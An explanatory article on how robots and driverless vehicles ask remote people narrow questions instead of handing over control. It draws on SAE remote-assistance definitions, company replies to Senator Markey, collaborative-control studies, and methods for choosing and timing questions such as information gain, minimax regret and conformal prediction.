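# Asking a person one question instead of handing over the task: how robots can keep the work and pass on only the decision

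## What is the difference between asking a person a question and handing over the task?

Robots and driverless vehicles do most of their work with nobody at the controls, but they still meet situations that their software cannot resolve. For example, a road crew may have moved the lanes, or an object on the road might be a rock or a bag. A person then has to help, and engineers have designed two ways to provide that help. The machine can hand over the whole task, so that the person takes the controls until the problem has passed, or it can keep the task and ask only for the judgement it lacks. The design determines how much work the person has to do and how much the machine must be able to do alone while it waits.

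Much of the public detail on how this works comes from companies that run driverless vehicles, partly because US Senator Edward Markey asked for it. In February 2026 he wrote to such companies about the people who help their vehicles remotely. Seven replies are in a single file on his website, starting with Gerardo Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from the self-driving truck company Aurora.

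### One blocked lane, told twice

In Motional's reply of 3 March 2026, Samuel Wempe, who handles government relations for the robotaxi company, describes a car in a slow-moving pick-up area where traffic has temporarily blocked the way. The car's automated driving system (the hardware and software that drive it without a human driver) detects something unusual and brings the car to a safe stop. It then sends a request to a centre in Las Vegas, with the context and a proposed plan. An agent there, who can see through the car's exterior cameras, approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes in a row to pass on the outside instead of waiting for the traffic to clear. The automated driving system checks the surroundings again before moving, and if an object is in the path, the car stays where it is, whatever the agent suggested. The agent cannot steer, brake or accelerate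 the car. If no suggestion helps, the car remains stopped and Motional may send somebody to it.

Now suppose the same car had a remote driver. This method is well established, and *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) calls it direct control. A mobile network carries the sensor data to a person, who sends back steering angles, pedal positions and gear changes. At the blocked lane, this person has to find a gap in the outer lane and judge the speed of the cars coming up behind, all from a slightly delayed picture. They also steer through both lane changes, watch for anyone stepping out between the waiting cars, and give control back on the far side.

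Both cars get past the blockage. The difference lies in the work that moved to the person.

| Part of the task | The car asks a question | A person takes the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Car, though the agent also looks at the scene in order to answer | Person, through video |
| Judging whether to wait or go round | Person | Person |
| Planning the way through | Car proposes, person may suggest another path | Person |
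| Moving | Car | Person |
| Monitoring | Car | Person |
| Recovering when something goes wrong | Car stops or stays stopped; field staff come if needed | Person, with an automatic stop if the connection fails |

The division is less clear in the row for perceiving than in the others. Nobody can judge a blocked lane without looking at it, so even a small question requires some perceiving. The agent needs some situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A remote driver needs much more, and has to keep it up to date for as long as the car is moving.

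Research on automation has long split tasks into parts this way. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the action. In these terms, Motional's car acquires the information, does most of the analysis and carries out the action, but opens the decision to a person. The paper also warns that automation changes what people do and can create new coordination work. This applies to both designs, and answering a machine's questions is one example of such work.

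### What makes a question narrow

A narrow question is a request for one judgement (a fact, a choice or an approval) that leaves the rest of the task with the machine. A full handover transfers continuous control to a person, who then perceives, decides and acts. The difference is who carries the operational burden, which is the continuing work of watching, planning, moving, keeping safe and recovering from errors. The person is the operator in both designs, whether on site or remote, though companies use their own job titles (Aurora has "specialists" and its competitor Zoox has "tacticians").

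One way to tell a question from a handover is to imagine that the person walks away halfway through. This is a better test than duration, since an operator may spend five minutes on a hard question and a remote driver may need only twenty seconds to clear an obstacle. If the person had taken over the whole task, the machine would be left without a driver. If they were only answering a narrow question, the machine should be no less safe than before, because it never gave up the task. Interiano describes a requirement of this sort at Aurora. If a specialist fails to respond for any reason, the truck's safety should not suffer, and the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

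A machine's safe waiting state is what it does until an answer comes. In driving, the end state is called the minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering body's standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may leave the active lanes before stopping, or it may stop in its lane of travel. "Safe" is therefore relative, since a car that waits for its answer in the middle of a busy road may shift some of its difficulty onto everyone behind it.

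A narrow question is also useful only if the machine can act on the answer. In the pick-up area, the car can either wait or change lanes, but it may not be able to determine which it should do. This is ambiguity, where the machine can carry out several plans but cannot determine which one is right or wanted. Roboticists can express it formally as a prediction set, the options that a machine cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. If both "wait" and "change lanes" remain in the set, there is a reason to ask. With incapability, none of the plans the machine can carry out would do the task, whatever the operator answers. For example, advice to change lanes does not help a car that is unable to do so.

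The mix of questions a machine asks seems to depend heavily on what it can already do. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. After the company improved lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres, the share fell to about 6%. Motional does not give the total number of interactions, so these percentages do not show how far the number of requests fell.

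### A scale of human input

Several designs fall between asking a person for a single "yes" and having them take the steering wheel. The list below orders them roughly by how much the person contributes.

1. Confirm a fact. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Researchers have built a version called perception modification, in which the operator draws a polygon round a doubtful object and the software reclassifies the area as free space or as an obstacle.
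2. Choose among options. The software computes many feasible paths, groups the similar ones and displays the best of each group. The operator picks one, and the software smooths it and drives it.
3. Approve a plan. Motional's agent does this at the blocked lane. May Mobility, another of the companies that replied to the senator, has its agents approve or suggest driving choices that fall outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour.
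4. Draw a path. The operator clicks points on a map or a camera image. The car fits a path to them, and may depart from it when its sensors pick up something in the way.
5. Carry out one step. In one research system the operator supplies a few metres of trajectory at a time, and the vehicle stops at the end of each piece unless another has arrived. Waymo, the largest of the robotaxi companies that replied, has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. By February 2026 it had never used the tool outside training.
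6. Control continuously. The operator has a wheel and pedals and drives. In a variant called shared control, software overrides any command that would cause a collision.

The research designs come from the survey by Majstorović and colleagues. The order of choosing and approving is debatable. Answering yes or no takes less time than choosing among four paths, but the person who approves has to check the whole plan, and at Motional may end up suggesting a different one.

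Confirming, choosing and approving are narrow questions as defined above, while continuous control is a full handover. Drawing a path and carrying out one step fall in between, because the person takes over the planning but the machine still does some or all of the moving. Designers therefore have more than two options, although the two extremes are the easiest to compare.

The less the person does, the more of the machine has to work, so asking only a question is an option mainly for robots that are already good at the job. Majstorović and colleagues point out that choosing among computed paths relieves the operator but requires working perception, trajectory planning and trajectory following. If the operator supplies the full trajectory, with speeds, the vehicle needs only its low-level control, so the method still works when perception or planning has failed. Direct control relies even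 less on the automation and more on the network and the human.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

The road vehicle industry has tried to set a formal boundary between asking a person for help and handing over the task. The boundary depends on who performs the dynamic driving task, which is the real-time work of steering a vehicle, controlling its speed, and watching and responding to the road. In J3016, SAE International defines remote assistance as event-driven help in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle "information or advice" so it can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The automated driving system still performs the entire driving task. In remote driving, a person at a distance performs part or all of that task in real time and has the authority to overrule the automated driving system on steering and speed.

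These definitions depend on who controls the vehicle's motion in real time, not on how much thinking the person does. In another example from the standard, a car is stuck at unannounced roadworks and a person gives it a new pathway around them. This takes substantial planning, but it still counts as assistance because the car does the driving. An assistant may also give the vehicle revised goals, but choosing its destination or when its trip starts is a separate function called dispatch.

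So the standard's two terms, remote assistance and remote driving, don't quite match the distinction between asking a question and handing over the task. Remote assistance covers every narrow question handled from a distance for a driverless car, but it also covers drawing a path, which is more than a narrow question. Remote driving includes performing only "part" of the task, so someone who works just the brake from a distance is driving remotely even though they haven't been handed the whole task.

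Two years later an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, tried to clear up the confusion between the two terms. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) describes assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle". It calls the conditions that prompt a request "triggers" and gives examples. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, concluded in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation, since the assistant has no safety-critical function. Courts and regulators may not agree. In August 2026 the consortium added SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), which concerns the assistants themselves.

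Sources differ somewhat on where the boundary lies. Majstorović and colleagues classify trajectory guidance, where the person supplies both path and speed, as remote driving. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, follow other researchers in classifying it as remote assistance. *Remote management operations* (EUCAD, 2024), slides from a European symposium on automated driving, includes "tactical" functions in remote assistance and excludes "operational" ones. A UN working group on automated driving had trouble agreeing on vocabulary. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to replace a passage about the lack of consensus with a statement that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing.

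Few of the people writing on this subject are disinterested, though that doesn't make their definitions or arguments wrong. Interiano writes that Aurora led the consortium's work on the definitions, and Aurora allows only assistance for its trucks. Hans, who argues that remote driving should be used more, works for Vay, a company that sells it.

### From taking orders to asking

The idea of dividing control between person and machine by degrees is much older than the driverless car. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and manipulators. They were interested in what they called supervisory control, where a human directs a system that can do some things by itself. Their report introduced the ten "levels of automation" that engineers still cite.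 At the bottom level the human does everything, and at the top the computer decides and acts alone. At a level near the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves, which is very nearly the arrangement in Motional's pick-up lane.

The machines of that period mostly carried out commands. One manipulator at the same laboratory could run a stored program for removing a nut from a bolt. It turned the nut, pulled on it, and measured the resistance. If the resistance was strong, the nut was still attached, and the arm turned it again. When the nut came free, control went back to the operator. The program had a rule for the one uncertainty its author had foreseen, but it had no way to ask a person about any others.

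The single ladder of levels also ranked a whole system as more or less automatic, which hid differences between its parts. A car that perceives and moves by itself but asks a person for a decision is highly automatic in some parts and not in another. The four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later made these differences clear. Around the same time, researchers working on what they called collaborative control built robots that asked people questions. Language models have since made such exchanges much easier to build. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) describes humans using language to set tasks and robots using it to explain or check what they are about to do. In one system it covers, the robot generates a picture of the intended result before it starts, so the person can catch a misunderstanding early.

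### Two claims that need testing

People who favour narrow questions usually claim that a question burdens the person less than a handover would, and that the work turns out at least as well.

Limited direct evidence suggests that answering a question takes less effort than taking over the task. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) reports a single study in which operators who only corrected what the car perceived had a lower mental load than those who controlled it directly. Staffing figures also suggest that questions require less human work. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, and they answer specific requests without continuously monitoring the cars. Assigning a remote driver to each moving car would require far more people. But the ratio of agents to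 cars depends on how rarely the cars request help, and it doesn't show how much effort each answer takes.

The claim about results is harder to settle because "as well" can refer to safety, finishing the job or the time it takes. The same 2024 evaluation found one study that compared trajectory guidance with direct control. Guidance was less affected by network delay and slippery roads but took longer. Hans and Walter think assistance inherently takes longer. In their analysis of a self-driving truck on a route between freight hubs, an assistant can help only after the truck has stopped, which interrupts the trip and may disturb traffic, whereas a remote driver can take over while the truck is still moving. They add that an assistant can resolve one local difficulty but cannot get a truck through several miles of missing lane markings. They accept that assistance is generally enough at weigh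 stations and toll booths, where the procedure is fixed and the truck has to stop anyway.

Their argument is based on use cases, not trials, and its premise about stopping looks too strong. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, its cars keep making their own driving decisions while a request is open, and usually resolve the matter before an agent replies. The point about the missing lane markings is harder to answer. A car that cannot drive a stretch of road will have the same trouble a hundred metres further on, and answering a string of easy questions may be more work for the operator than taking the wheel once.

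## How does a machine reduce a problem to one question?

A self-driving car that has stopped behind a delivery van has to work out whether the van is parked or about to move, whether the next lane is clear, and whether someone might step out from behind the van. The car can handle most of this alone. To ask a person about the rest, its software has to identify the one judgement it cannot make and phrase it as a narrow question that someone who has not followed the trip can answer in seconds.

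### The request cycle

Companies and researchers build this process in different ways, but a complete request has about ten steps.

1. Notice the difficulty. Some machines compare what should have happened with what did. Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014), in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, built a team of robots that assemble IKEA tables and check a list of conditions before and after every action. If a robot has tried to pick up a table leg and the tracking system shows no leg in its gripper, the action has failed. Other machines detect that several plans are still plausible, and ask once their uncertainty passes some threshold.
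2. Enter or keep a safe waiting state. A moving car may carry on for now if the difficulty is far enough ahead.
3. Find the missing judgement. "The lane is blocked" describes a difficulty. Whether the van is parked is a judgement that would let the car continue.
4. Generate plans the machine can execute. The car might wait behind the van or pass it on the left.
5. Choose the question whose answer best separates those plans.
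6. Attach the evidence a person needs to answer it, such as a camera view with the van marked.
7. Receive the answer, and match it to the request it belongs to.
8. Check the answer against the present scene. May Mobility's vehicles can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion, according to the company's reply to Senator Markey, and its system blocks commands that have expired.
9. Act, using the machine's own planning and control.
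10. Log the exchange. May Mobility opens a ticket so that staff can review what the agent proposed. Motional also turns plans that people have reviewed into training data, which should reduce the need to ask again.

Finding the missing judgement and generating plans depend on each other. The car cannot determine whether the van's driver has gone for lunch, but this matters only if the car has different plans for a parked van and one about to leave.

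### How Waymo's cars ask

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares a car's request for help to phoning a friend. Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, describes these requests in more detail in Waymo's letter of 17 February 2026. The car starts every request, and may ask as an extra precaution even when it could proceed confidently. Software then matches the request with an available agent certified for that kind of request. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. ABC15, an Arizona television station, reports that some arrive as multiple-choice questions.

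An answer takes a matter of seconds on average. The median network delay is only about 150 milliseconds each way for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad, so most of the wait probably comes from the person looking, thinking and responding. A clearer question might therefore save more time than a faster network.

Waymo's cars, like Motional's, can refuse the advice. McNamara points to a video in which an agent suggests a route and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space. The agent then proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so.

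This check protects against answers that conflict with what the car can sense. It gives much less protection when the car asks about something its sensors can't settle, because the car then has little to check the answer against. A wrong answer about a school bus in Austin got through this way.

The cars usually settle the matter before an agent replies, but McNamara doesn't say how often the software worked out the answer and how often the obstacle left. Either way, the system has to be able to withdraw a question. Asking early lets the car keep working on the problem while it waits for a reply, but agents then spend some of their attention on questions that no longer matter.

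### The person as a source of perception and judgement

Terrence Fong developed an early version of this design in a 2001 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. Fong, Thorpe and Baur, in *Robot as Partner*, call it collaborative control. The robot treats the person as a source of perception or judgement, much like another software module. In their example, a robot's range sensors give conflicting readings about whether something is in its way. Without help, the robot risks a long delay if it waits, a wasted trip if it makes a detour, or a collision if it drives on. With collaborative control, it sends the person a camera image and asks whether the way is blocked. The person may see that it is clear.

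In their system, each question has a priority and an expiry time, along with the expertise and accuracy that a useful answer requires. Software uses these attributes to decide which question to show first. If nobody responds, the robot may change its behaviour, for example by acting more independently.

Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) tried this with one operator and two robots in *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control*. A robot posted near a door detected movement and sent the operator a picture with a box round the moving area and the message "Motion detected. Is this an intruder? If you answer 'y', I will follow him." This told the operator what the robot had detected, what judgement it needed and what it would do with the answer. They suggested that if the operator did not reply, the robot might follow the possible intruder until told to stop. A designer could reasonably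 choose to have the robot stay where it is instead, since the person might be an innocent visitor.

Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003), in *Robot, asker of questions*, then watched eight volunteers who had never used the system each spend about an hour driving a small wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory with a handheld computer. A light blinked on the screen when the robot had a question. Novices explored the room, while those classed as experts first drove through a narrow doorway. The researchers triggered questions by feeding the robot false readings, such as a rising temperature, and repeatedly asked the volunteers to explain what they were doing.

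The volunteers answered the same question differently. When the robot stopped because of the simulated heat and asked for a new safety limit, two people set the limit as high as they could so that it would not interrupt them again. Another raised it slightly and expected a second question. Their answers about temperature partly reflected how much each person minded interruptions.

Repeated questions annoyed people. The battery voltage fluctuated as the robot turned, so the robot kept stopping to ask about low power. One volunteer compared these messages to spam and ignored them, assuming they were all the same. Another tired of getting several different questions in quick succession and stopped answering until the robot would not move. Some people were so absorbed in driving that they missed the blinking light, and the robot's questions expired before they saw them.

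The question "Can I drive through?" came with a picture from the robot's front camera, but one volunteer could not tell which gap the question referred to. The researchers suggested marking the obstacle or the intended route on the image.

The same question also provided the best evidence that a short answer can be enough. Two volunteers noticed that the robot asked it in tight spaces, so they got the robot through a narrow opening by driving it up to the gap, waiting for the question and answering yes. The other volunteers, who had not noticed this, could not get the robot through.

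The study was small and based on observation and interviews. It did not compare collaborative control with direct control, though the researchers proposed doing so in future work. Its volunteers had to stop driving to answer questions, whereas Waymo's remote assistants wait for requests, so the findings about interruption may be less relevant to remote assistance than those about repeated, expired and unclear questions.

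### Which question is worth asking?

Fong and colleagues suggested measuring the value of questions in bits, the unit of information theory. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose that a household robot has picked up a bowl and has four plans. It could put the bowl in the dishwasher, with probability 0.4 that this is what the owner wants, or on the top, middle or bottom shelf of a cupboard, with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its uncertainty, or entropy, is

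H = −(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.85 bits.

Entropy measures uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has one bit of it. The information gained from a question is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

Suppose the robot asks, "Does it go in the dishwasher?" A yes leaves no uncertainty. A no, which has probability 0.6, leaves three shelves with probabilities of about 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and an entropy of 1.46 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.6 × 1.46, or about 0.88 bits, so the question yields about 0.97 bits of information.

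A question that splits the probability evenly gives slightly more information. "Is it either the dishwasher or the bottom shelf?" has a 0.5 chance of a yes and yields 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no question can. These figures assume the owner always answers correctly. If one answer in ten were wrong, the even split would yield only about 0.53 bits.

By this measure, the robot should ask the question that gives an even split. But all three shelves are in the same cupboard, so three of the four plans begin with carrying the bowl there. The table shows how useful each question is for choosing the first action, assuming correct answers.

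| Question | Information gained | Chance that the next action is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 60% |
| Is it the dishwasher? | 0.97 bits | 100% |
| Is it the dishwasher or the bottom shelf? | 1.00 bit | 90% |
| Is it the middle shelf? | 0.72 bits | 60% |

Only the dishwasher question settles the robot's next action. If the person answers yes to the even-split question, the dishwasher is four times as likely as the bottom shelf, so the robot goes to the dishwasher and is wrong one time in five. The middle-shelf question reduces uncertainty considerably but gives the robot no better chance of going to the right place. The choice of shelf can wait until the robot reaches the cupboard, where it may see a stack of matching bowls and not need to ask.

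So it is better for the machine to choose the question whose answer is expected to most improve what it does. That improvement also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Washing a clean bowl wastes some water, but putting a dirty one among the clean ones may be worse.

Robots rarely get a short list of possible goals. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) studied a cooking robot that starts without a list of possible dishes. A language model proposes likely goals from what the person has said and done, and revises them as the cooking continues. When uncertainty is high enough to justify an interruption, the system considers questions about preferences, ingredients or appliances. It estimates how each possible answer would change the probabilities of the goals, then picks the question expected to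 reduce uncertainty (entropy) the most. For example, "Should the dish be warm or chilled?" separates oatmeal from a fruit parfait.

In 967 simulated trials, the robot asked about 1.9 questions per trial. Without questions, its top guess about the dish was right 57.5% of the time, and it took an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps per meal. With questions and a small language model, accuracy rose to 75.2% and unnecessary steps fell to 4.1. A larger model reduced the unnecessary steps to 3.1. With the small model, the questions improved the robot's guesses more than its actions. This may be because many dishes share their early steps, so a better guess often doesn't change the next step.

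Their calculation also treats every answer as equally likely, which is convenient but can distort the choice. In the bowl example, it would give "Is it the bottom shelf?" about 1.08 bits instead of 0.47, and rank it above the even split. The simulated cooks never made mistakes, and the tests with a real robot consisted of three trials with people from the research group. In one, the robot asked whether the person would use the pan or the bowl, heard "the bowl" and correctly concluded that they were making a salad, but it still made one mistake, pouring oil into the bowl.

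People also infer what a robot has learned from the questions it asks, and an efficient question can mislead them. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that has learned where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. To find out, it may show the person one low movement and one high movement and ask which is better. If only the low movement ends with the dishes stacked correctly, the person may think the robot is still unsure about stacking. In their experiments, questions chosen only for the information they would give the robot showed people no more about what it had learned than random questions did. When the robot also considered what its questions would show people, it learned just as quickly and people understood its progress better. In the dishes example, it would show two movements that differ in height but both end with the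 dishes stacked correctly.

### Choosing a few permissions

Sometimes a machine needs permission for several things and can't reliably estimate how likely the person is to grant each one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) consider such a case in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. A robot has to turn off a switch in another part of a building. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. The alternatives all require opening a certain door, and the faster ones also require moving a box. The owner has not said which of these actions are acceptable, so the robot treats each one as forbidden until the owner permits it.

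The method first discards questions that could not matter. It works out the best plan for the different combinations of permissions the owner might give. If none of those plans would move a certain box, the robot does not need to ask about it. In the paper's example, this leaves the carpet, one door and two boxes to ask about, and rules out a third box and another door.

The robot may still have more questions than the owner wants to answer, so the method picks a limited number of them using the minimax-regret rule. For each possible set of questions, it looks for the situation in which a different set would have been better by the largest margin. This margin is the set's maximum regret, and the method chooses the set for which it is smallest.

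In a made-up example, the robot already has a permitted route that takes 20 seconds, and it can ask for only one more permission. Crossing the carpet would cut the trip to 8 seconds, and opening a door would cut it to 12.

- If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the owner refuses but would have allowed the door. The robot takes 20 seconds when it could have taken 12, a regret of 8.
- If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the owner refuses but would have allowed the carpet. The robot takes 20 seconds when it could have taken 8, a regret of 12.

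The robot should therefore ask about the carpet. The rule needs no probabilities, which is useful when the robot has no basis for estimating them. But it can waste a question, because the robot would still ask about the carpet if the owner were almost certain to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials on a small grid with ten randomly placed carpets. It found queries as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. Its advantage over simpler methods was greatest when the robot could ask about only a few of many relevant carpets. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, it hardly mattered which ones it chose. The method assumes that the robot has a complete and correct model of its surroundings, which can be guaranteed in a simulation but not in a real house.

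In that work, the robot already had one safe route and was looking for a better one. A follow-up by the same group, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, considers a robot with no known safe route. The robot aims to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with the fewest questions on average. Such a proof is useful because it shows that the robot can't do the task safely, so the robot can stop asking and get another kind of help.

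### Putting the request into words

Once the machine has chosen what to ask, it still has to word the request so that a person understands it. The furniture robots built by Tellex and colleagues show one way to approach this. When something goes wrong, they first compute what a person could do to fix it, such as handing over a particular table leg. A request for physical action isn't a narrow question as defined here, but the problem of wording it is much the same.

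The robots use a method called inverse semantics. They have a statistical model for interpreting instructions, and they run it in reverse to predict how a person would interpret each sentence they might speak. In simplified form, the score of a sentence is

score = how well it fits the intended action ÷ how well it fits all the possible actions, added together.

If there are several white legs in the room, "Give me the white leg" could describe handing over any of them, so it scores low. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" picks out a single leg and scores higher. A version of the method that ignores the other possible actions tends to choose the shorter, ambiguous sentence.

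The researchers tested the wording online by showing people a picture and a request, then asking them to choose the matching action from five videos. With "Help me", people chose correctly 21% of the time, about the same as guessing. They chose correctly 47% of the time with fill-in-the-blank templates, 64% with the method that modelled the listener, and 94% with requests written by hand. Many of the remaining errors came from ambiguous words, as when people confused a leg "near" the table with one "under" it.

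They also ran a study with real robots and 16 people, who worked on a separate assembly task and helped when asked. People helped without errors 57% of the time when the robot said "Please help me" and 78% of the time when it made a specific request. The share of interventions that eventually succeeded rose from 70% to 80%, but this difference was not statistically significant, probably because people had up to 60 seconds to try different things. A vague request may still get the job done, but the person has to do more to find out what is wrong.

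Inverse semantics assumes one kind of listener, but real helpers differ in what they know. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave identical requests to players of an online game, only some of whom could see labels for the rooms, robot parts or controls. Players who saw the labels succeeded 76.2% of the time and those who didn't succeeded 47.9% of the time, even though the people who wrote the requests knew what their readers might lack.

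Uninformed players who had to connect two robot parts with invented names such as "Vornak" succeeded more often when requests described the parts' colour or shape as well as naming them. With requests written by language models, uninformed players succeeded 57.5% of the time and informed players 73.9%. The results for human writers were collected separately, so these figures are not evidence that models write better requests than people. The players also could not ask for clarification, as a remote assistant or bystander often can.

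A general request for clarification is not much more useful than "Help me". According to Hunt and colleagues, robots that ask about the exact difficulty, such as whether the object is to the left of another one, do better than robots that ask the person to reword the instruction.

### What makes a question answerable

A good question asks for one judgement. "Is the van parked, and is it safe to pass?" asks for two, and a person who is sure about the first but not the second can't answer it well. The car should ask about the van and check the passing lane itself. The even split in the bowl example also fails this test, because "the dishwasher or the bottom shelf" makes sense as a group only in a calculation.

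The options should include "none of these" and "cannot tell". If the person answers "none of these", the machine's list is wrong. The machine may need to generate new plans, and if it cannot, the problem is incapability. If the person answers "cannot tell", the list may be fine but the person lacks the evidence to choose, so the machine should send another view or ask someone else. Without these options, a person may pick the least bad answer, and the machine will treat a guess as a fact. The machine should also give these answers some probability. The robot with the bowl had divided all its probability among four places, leaving no chance that the owner wanted the bowl left on the table.

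The view has to show the thing in question and enough of its surroundings for the person to judge. A single close-up is probably not enough to tell whether a van is parked, but a few seconds of video would show whether its brake lights have gone off or somebody has got out. The software should mark the van, since there may be two, and timestamp the image so that the person can tell if it is old.

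The question also needs a deadline and a stated default. The deadline should depend on how long the answer will remain useful, and the machine should discard late answers. Otherwise, when many cars ask at once, as happened during a blackout in San Francisco, a car may receive advice about a scene that has changed. The default is what the machine will do if the person doesn't respond. The furniture robots waited 60 seconds and then moved on to another part of the table, which worked because there was other work to do. A car's default would normally be its safe waiting state.

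The car behind the delivery van might send a short video with the van outlined and ask, "Is this van parked, about to move, or neither? You can also answer 'cannot tell'. If you don't answer within 30 seconds, the car will keep waiting." If the person chooses "parked", the car looks for a gap and passes when its own sensors show that the lane is clear. If the van drives away before the person answers, the car withdraws the question.

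## When should the machine ask at all?

Even a clear question interrupts somebody and delays the task, and the answer may be wrong. A machine that already has a good guess may do better to act on it. How good the guess has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much an answer would help.

### The threshold for asking

Suppose that someone tells a household robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are several bowls on the counter. The robot has a best guess about which one the person means. Let p be the probability that this guess is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of interrupting the person. People make mistakes too, so let r be the loss the robot should still expect after it hears the answer. The robot should ask when

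(1 − p) × L > c + r.

The left side is the expected loss from acting on the guess. Rearranging gives a threshold probability, and the robot should ask when its confidence is lower:

p < 1 − (c + r) / L.

If heating the wrong bowl wastes ten minutes, a question takes one minute of the person's time, and the person answers wrongly one time in twenty, then r is 0.05 × 10, or half a minute. The threshold is 1 − 1.5/10, or 0.85, so a robot should ask if it is 80% sure but not if it is 90% sure.

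The person's reliability limits how high the threshold can go. As mistakes become more serious, the minute of interruption matters less, but in this example the threshold never rises above 0.95, because a robot that is right more often than the person gains nothing by simply doing what the person says.

Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* set out this kind of reasoning for office software at Microsoft. A program called LookOut read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz assigned a value between 0 and 1 to each combination of action and user goal, and the program chose the action with the highest expected value.

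A program that can open the user's calendar, do nothing, or ask needs two thresholds. Suppose the right choice between opening the calendar and doing nothing is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 whatever the user wants. If p is the probability that the user wants the calendar, opening it is worth p and doing nothing is worth 1 − p. The program should do nothing when p is below 0.2, open the calendar when p is above 0.8, and ask in between. If the user is concentrating on something else, asking might be worth only 0.6, and the program should then ask only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. If asking is worth less than 0.5, the program should never ask.

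Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, worked out the threshold for a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task and has to choose a repair. They measured costs in retries. The right repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 including the repair that follows, and a question costs 3. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own guess. The expected costs are then

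acting: 11 − 10p
asking: 6 − 1.5p

These are equal when p is about 0.59. If the person always answered correctly, the threshold would be 0.70, so the robot should ask less often when answers are less reliable. The penalty for asking matters even more. With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 0.82, with 6 it is 0.24, and with 10 the robot should never ask.

### Turning confidence into a prediction set

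The threshold is useful only if p is calibrated, meaning that guesses the robot gives an 80% chance are right about 80% of the time. A robot that reports 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time would pass the 0.85 threshold and act when it should ask.

Many robots now use language models to plan, and these models can be confident when they are wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presented KnowNo, a system that addresses this with conformal prediction. This statistical method turns confidence scores, even poor ones, into prediction sets with a chosen error rate.

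KnowNo has a language model write four possible next actions, then adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The model answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right, and the probability it gives to each letter becomes that option's confidence. A language model tends to give longer sentences lower probabilities, and comparing letters instead of sentences avoids this problem.

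The designers also need calibration cases, which are example tasks where a person has marked the correct option. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct option.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the designer permits an error rate of 15%. The method sorts the scores and takes the 85th smallest, since (99 + 1) × 0.85 = 85. If that score is 0.80, the model gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.20 in 85 of the cases. From then on, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20.

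Now the robot has to decide which bowl to heat:

| Option | Probability | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl | 0.55 | Yes |
| Ceramic bowl | 0.30 | Yes |
| Metal bowl | 0.10 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks, "The plastic bowl or the ceramic one?" If the plastic bowl had a probability of 0.85 and the ceramic one 0.10, only the plastic bowl would remain, and the robot would heat it without asking.

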